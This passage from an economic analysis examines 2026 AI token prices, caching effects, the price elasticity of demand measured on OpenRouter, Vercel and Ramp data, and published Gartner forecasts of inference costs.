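The mix can also push the average price up. In May, tokens on the gateway rose 20% and spending rose 43%, so customers paid almost 20% more per token, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the price then fell another 23.2% in August, when open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens. By the October edition of Vercel's index, which Woolf cites, the average price was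 43.3% of April's, while total spending had continued to rise.

Caching makes average prices even harder to interpret. Fresh input to GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 and cached input costs 10 cents, so a customer whose cached share rises from 50% to 95% pays 81% less per input token on average, with no change in any list price. Agents repeat so much of their input that growth in their use alone lowers the average price.

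Some figures reported as spending are actually prices. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from the data firm Silicon Data. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes that index as an average price per million tokens, weighted by volume. If this description is right, it was the average price that doubled, presumably because customers were moving to more expensive models. The index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had fallen below $1 by October.

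#### How much demand responds to price

Economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, then

**new spending ÷ old spending = (old price ÷ new price)^(elasticity − 1)**

At an elasticity of 1, extra use exactly offsets the lower price, so spending stays the same. If the price halves, spending doubles at an elasticity of 2, rises 15% at 1.2 and falls 29% at 0.5.

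In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand just above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%. Their preferred estimate uses day-to-day price differences between companies hosting the same model. Customers can easily switch between hosts, so usage across the whole market should respond less to price, and the researchers doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run.

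A discount on one model raises the same problem. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI's Terra and Luna were discounted on OpenRouter, the model marketplace, their share of tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, but 5.3 of the 7.1 percentage points gained came from competitors. Data on the two models alone would show a very large response to price, although much of it was usage moving from one company to another.

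OpenRouter's elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth, through mid-November. Over the year to that point, paid token use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, but in the latest four weeks token use rose 39% and spending didn't grow (EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026)). Better agents and new customers probably explain more of the high readings earlier in the year than falling prices do, since use would have grown quickly even at constant prices.

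Business customers show a similar slowdown. Ramp, which manages companies' spending, found that token use kept rising in August and September while spending on tokens stayed flat. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending rose just 1.65% in October. Spending growth slowed partly because companies had begun to steer employees toward mid-range models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the most powerful models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

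Ramp and OpenRouter both miss a lot of spending, including most large contracts made through cloud companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, so a flat line in Ramp's data doesn't mean the whole market was flat.

In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) argues that cheaper tokens alone won't increase AI revenue, because prices are falling about as fast as volume is growing. This matches OpenRouter's data for the latest weeks but not Vercel's for July, when volume grew far faster than the price fell. With an elasticity of 1.2, the price cut in the growth scenario would raise spending by only about 31% over two years. Anyone forecasting much faster growth in spending therefore has to assume new uses, longer tasks or more expensive models, and should state how much of the growth comes from each.

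### Published forecasts

Gartner's best-known forecast, from March 2026, is that running a model with a trillion weights will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% cut over five years means the cost falls by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a dollar of cost would fall to 40 cents in two years, close to the result of the pause scenario and well above the 26 cents in the growth scenario.

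Gartner forecasts a slower decline than the measured trends show, but most of those trends use a different unit. Gartner forecasts the cost of running a model of a fixed size, while the studies of benchmark prices track the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. Algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, as estimated from open-weight models, would cut the cost of a fixed capability by 99.6% in five years, before counting cheaper chips. Much of that reduction would come from using smaller models, which Gartner's unit excludes.

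Even at a fixed size, the model can change. A later model with a trillion weights that used half as many per token as Kimi K2.6 would count toward the 90% fall in cost that Gartner forecasts, though its abilities would be different. Gartner lists model design among the causes of the fall, along with better chips, fuller use of them and processors built for inference.

In the closest measurement, Microsoft found that software alone raised tokens per GPU by a factor of 1.9 in a year for the GPT-4o family. One good year is weak evidence about the next five, but it makes a factor of 1.6 from software, chips and model design combined look cautious.

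In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the inference cost of an agentic workflow, a job that an agent carries out in many steps, would increase more than fivefold through 2028. The two forecasts are compatible. If the increase is measured from 2026 and the cost of a given amount of work falls by a factor of 1.6 a year, each workflow would have to involve nearly 13 times as much work, by using more tokens, larger models or both.

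Gartner (2026) forecast in January that resolving one customer-service case with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030. This is the cost to the AI company's customer, so it includes the AI company's profit and the pay of skilled staff. At GPT-6.1 Sol's current price, $3 buys 1.5 million tokens of fresh input, far more than an ordinary complaint should need. Most of the $3 would therefore have to come from much longer cases, higher prices or costs other than tokens, and a 90% fall in the cost of serving would do little to keep the total below $3.
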